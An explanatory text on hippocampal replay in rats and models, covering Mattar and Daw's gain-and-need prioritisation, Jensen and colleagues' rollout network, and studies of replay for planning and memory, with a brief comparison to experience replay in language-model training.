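### Which experiences are worth replaying?

DQN gives every stored experience the same chance of being replayed. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a model that instead ranks replays by how much they would improve future choices. *Exploring replay* explains that each replayed step updates the estimated value of one action in one place, and that the update matters only if it changes what the animal would do there.

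The update has the same form as in DQN. The new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next place. The benefit of replaying action a_k in place s_k is

gain(s_k, a_k) × need(s_k).

Gain is the improvement in expected reward each time the animal visits the place:

gain = Σ_a [π_new(a | s_k) − π_old(a | s_k)] · Q_new(s_k, a).

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the update, and Q_new is the updated value of each action. Need is the expected number of future visits to the place, with later visits counting for less:

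need = Σ_i γ^i · P(the animal is at s_k after i steps).

Suppose a rat always takes the arm it values more. It values the left arm at 0.6 and the right at 0.5, and a replay raises the right arm's value to 0.9. The rat will go right, so the gain is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it will reach the junction once, in two steps, and γ is 0.9, the need is 0.9² = 0.81 and the replay is worth 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.24. If the junction is 20 steps away, the replay is worth about 0.04. If the replay had instead raised the left arm's value to 0.9, the gain would be zero, because the rat would have gone left anyway.

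The model accounts for both forward and backward replay. Need is usually greatest just ahead of the animal, which favours forward replay before a run. An unexpected reward creates the most gain just behind the animal, where learning of the reward could change what it chooses, which favours backward replay. Simulated animals learned fastest with ranked replay, more slowly with random replay, and slowest with none. They could still learn without replay, so disrupting replay should slow learning but not prevent it.

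*ExGRPO* found something similar in language models. Returning fully solved questions to replay lowered performance, apparently because they taught the model little and displaced questions of medium difficulty. In Mattar and Daw's terms, replaying a question that the model always answers correctly has almost no gain. This is an effect of what was replayed, since the model still replayed past attempts but learned less from them.

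The model does not fully explain how a brain chooses what to replay. An animal could calculate the gain exactly only if it knew, before a replay, how that replay would change its choices. The simulated animal also based its choices only on its location, so it could not learn the outbound rule on the W-track, where the right choice depends on the previous visit.

### A network that imagines routes

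In Mattar and Daw's model, replay changes stored values even when it happens just before a choice. Jensen and colleagues showed that something like replay can also improve a choice while a network's weights stay fixed.

Jensen and colleagues trained a network to find a hidden goal in a four-by-four maze and return to it as often as possible within 20 seconds. Each time it reached the goal, it restarted from a random square. The walls and the goal changed between episodes. After 8 million episodes, they fixed the network's weights, so it could adapt to a new maze only through changes in its activity.

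At each step, the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which took 120 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues call an imagined route a rollout. During a rollout, the network chose up to eight imaginary moves, one at a time, while an internal model of the maze predicted where each would lead. The network then received the list of moves as input, along with a signal for whether the route had reached the goal. Jensen and colleagues did not specify when the network should use rollouts. After training, it used about 30% of its steps for them, mostly in situations where human players also took longer to think.

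Jensen and colleagues then changed the rollouts in five trained networks.

- Preventing rollouts reduced the number of rewards the networks collected.
- Keeping the number of rollouts the same but randomising their timing also reduced it.
- Forcing more rollouts at the start of a return trip, up to at least 15, shortened the route to the goal.
- When the networks ran the same number of rollouts but received no information from them, the improvement was much smaller.

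The last test rules out extra computing time as the main explanation. It also resembles a readout test, because the imagined route still occurs but its result cannot reach the part of the network that chooses. The equivalent in a rat would be to leave the ripple intact and block its effect on the prefrontal cortex, which Jensen and colleagues compare with the main network.

They also tested how the content of a rollout affects the network's next move. Starting from the same maze, location and internal activity, they sampled imagined routes until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. A successful rollout made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. Everything before the two rollouts was identical, so the difference must have come from the rollouts. The route and the success signal both differed, so the comparison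 doesn't separate their effects.

This result complicates the ideal experiment in rats. Installing a replay of the left arm might not produce more left turns, because a rat that uses replay to evaluate its options could turn right if the replayed path leads nowhere. If half the replays raised the chance of a left turn by 20 percentage points and half lowered it by 20, the average effect would be zero even though every replay influenced the choice. The experimenter would therefore need to know what the rat expects to find at the end of the path.

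Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recordings from three rats that repeatedly returned to a known home location in a maze with changing walls. They analysed only replays that started at the rat's current location. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next move 62% of the time, compared with 40% for unsuccessful replays. They found no significant difference on trips to unknown locations. These results favour the planning hypothesis more than Gillespie and colleagues' results do, but the rats' intention to go home could have influenced both the replay and the move.

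Later replays within a pause were also more likely to reach home than earlier ones, as were the network's later rollouts. Each replay may have improved the rat's plan, or the rat may have stopped replaying once it found a good route. Jensen and colleagues could rule out the second explanation in the network by updating it with one rollout and measuring its accuracy with a separate one, but they could not do this in rats.

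The network shows that replay could guide a choice, but not whether it does so in a rat. Jensen and colleagues built in the channel that delivers each imagined route, so the network only had to learn to use it during training. No one has yet shown whether the brain has such a channel.

The two models differ in how long the effects of disruption should last. If replay works by changing stored values, preventing it before one choice should also make later choices worse, until further experience or replay supplies the missing updates. If it works only through temporary activity, the harm should end when that activity does. Replay could work in both ways, and Jensen and colleagues regard the fast mechanism, which relies on temporary activity, as compatible with slower changes in connections.

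### Replay as preparation for later choices

Replay might also prepare an animal for a particular place it will visit later. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) propose that the hippocampus builds maps from reusable parts. Some neurons respond when a wall, object or reward is at a certain distance and direction. The hippocampus could combine this information with a location to form a memory such as "from here, the reward is three steps north".

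Bakermans and colleagues showed in simulations why such memories would be useful. They trained networks to choose the best move based on a description of the animal's situation. Networks given only the animal's location did well in a familiar maze but failed when the walls or reward moved, while those given the distance and direction to each wall and reward also chose well in new mazes.

An animal could form these memories by walking to every location, but replay would let it form them without moving. Bakermans and colleagues call the result a memory of the future, because it contains information about what to do in a place before the animal has done it there. In two sets of recordings, they found that replay after the discovery of a landmark preceded new or stronger firing at distant locations. When the landmark moved, a new firing location appeared at the same distance and direction from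 its new position. They did not disrupt replay, so the recordings cannot show that replay caused these changes.

If they are right, preventing a rat from replaying one place should make it choose badly the next time it arrives there, even much later. An experimenter who measured only average learning could not tell which place the rat had failed to replay.

Replay for planning and replay for memory may also occur at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people showed stronger replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, with no choice coming up, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. If rats do something similar, disrupting every ripple removes both kinds of replay. Disrupting ripples only before choices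 in some sessions, and only after rewards in others, would better test what each kind contributes.
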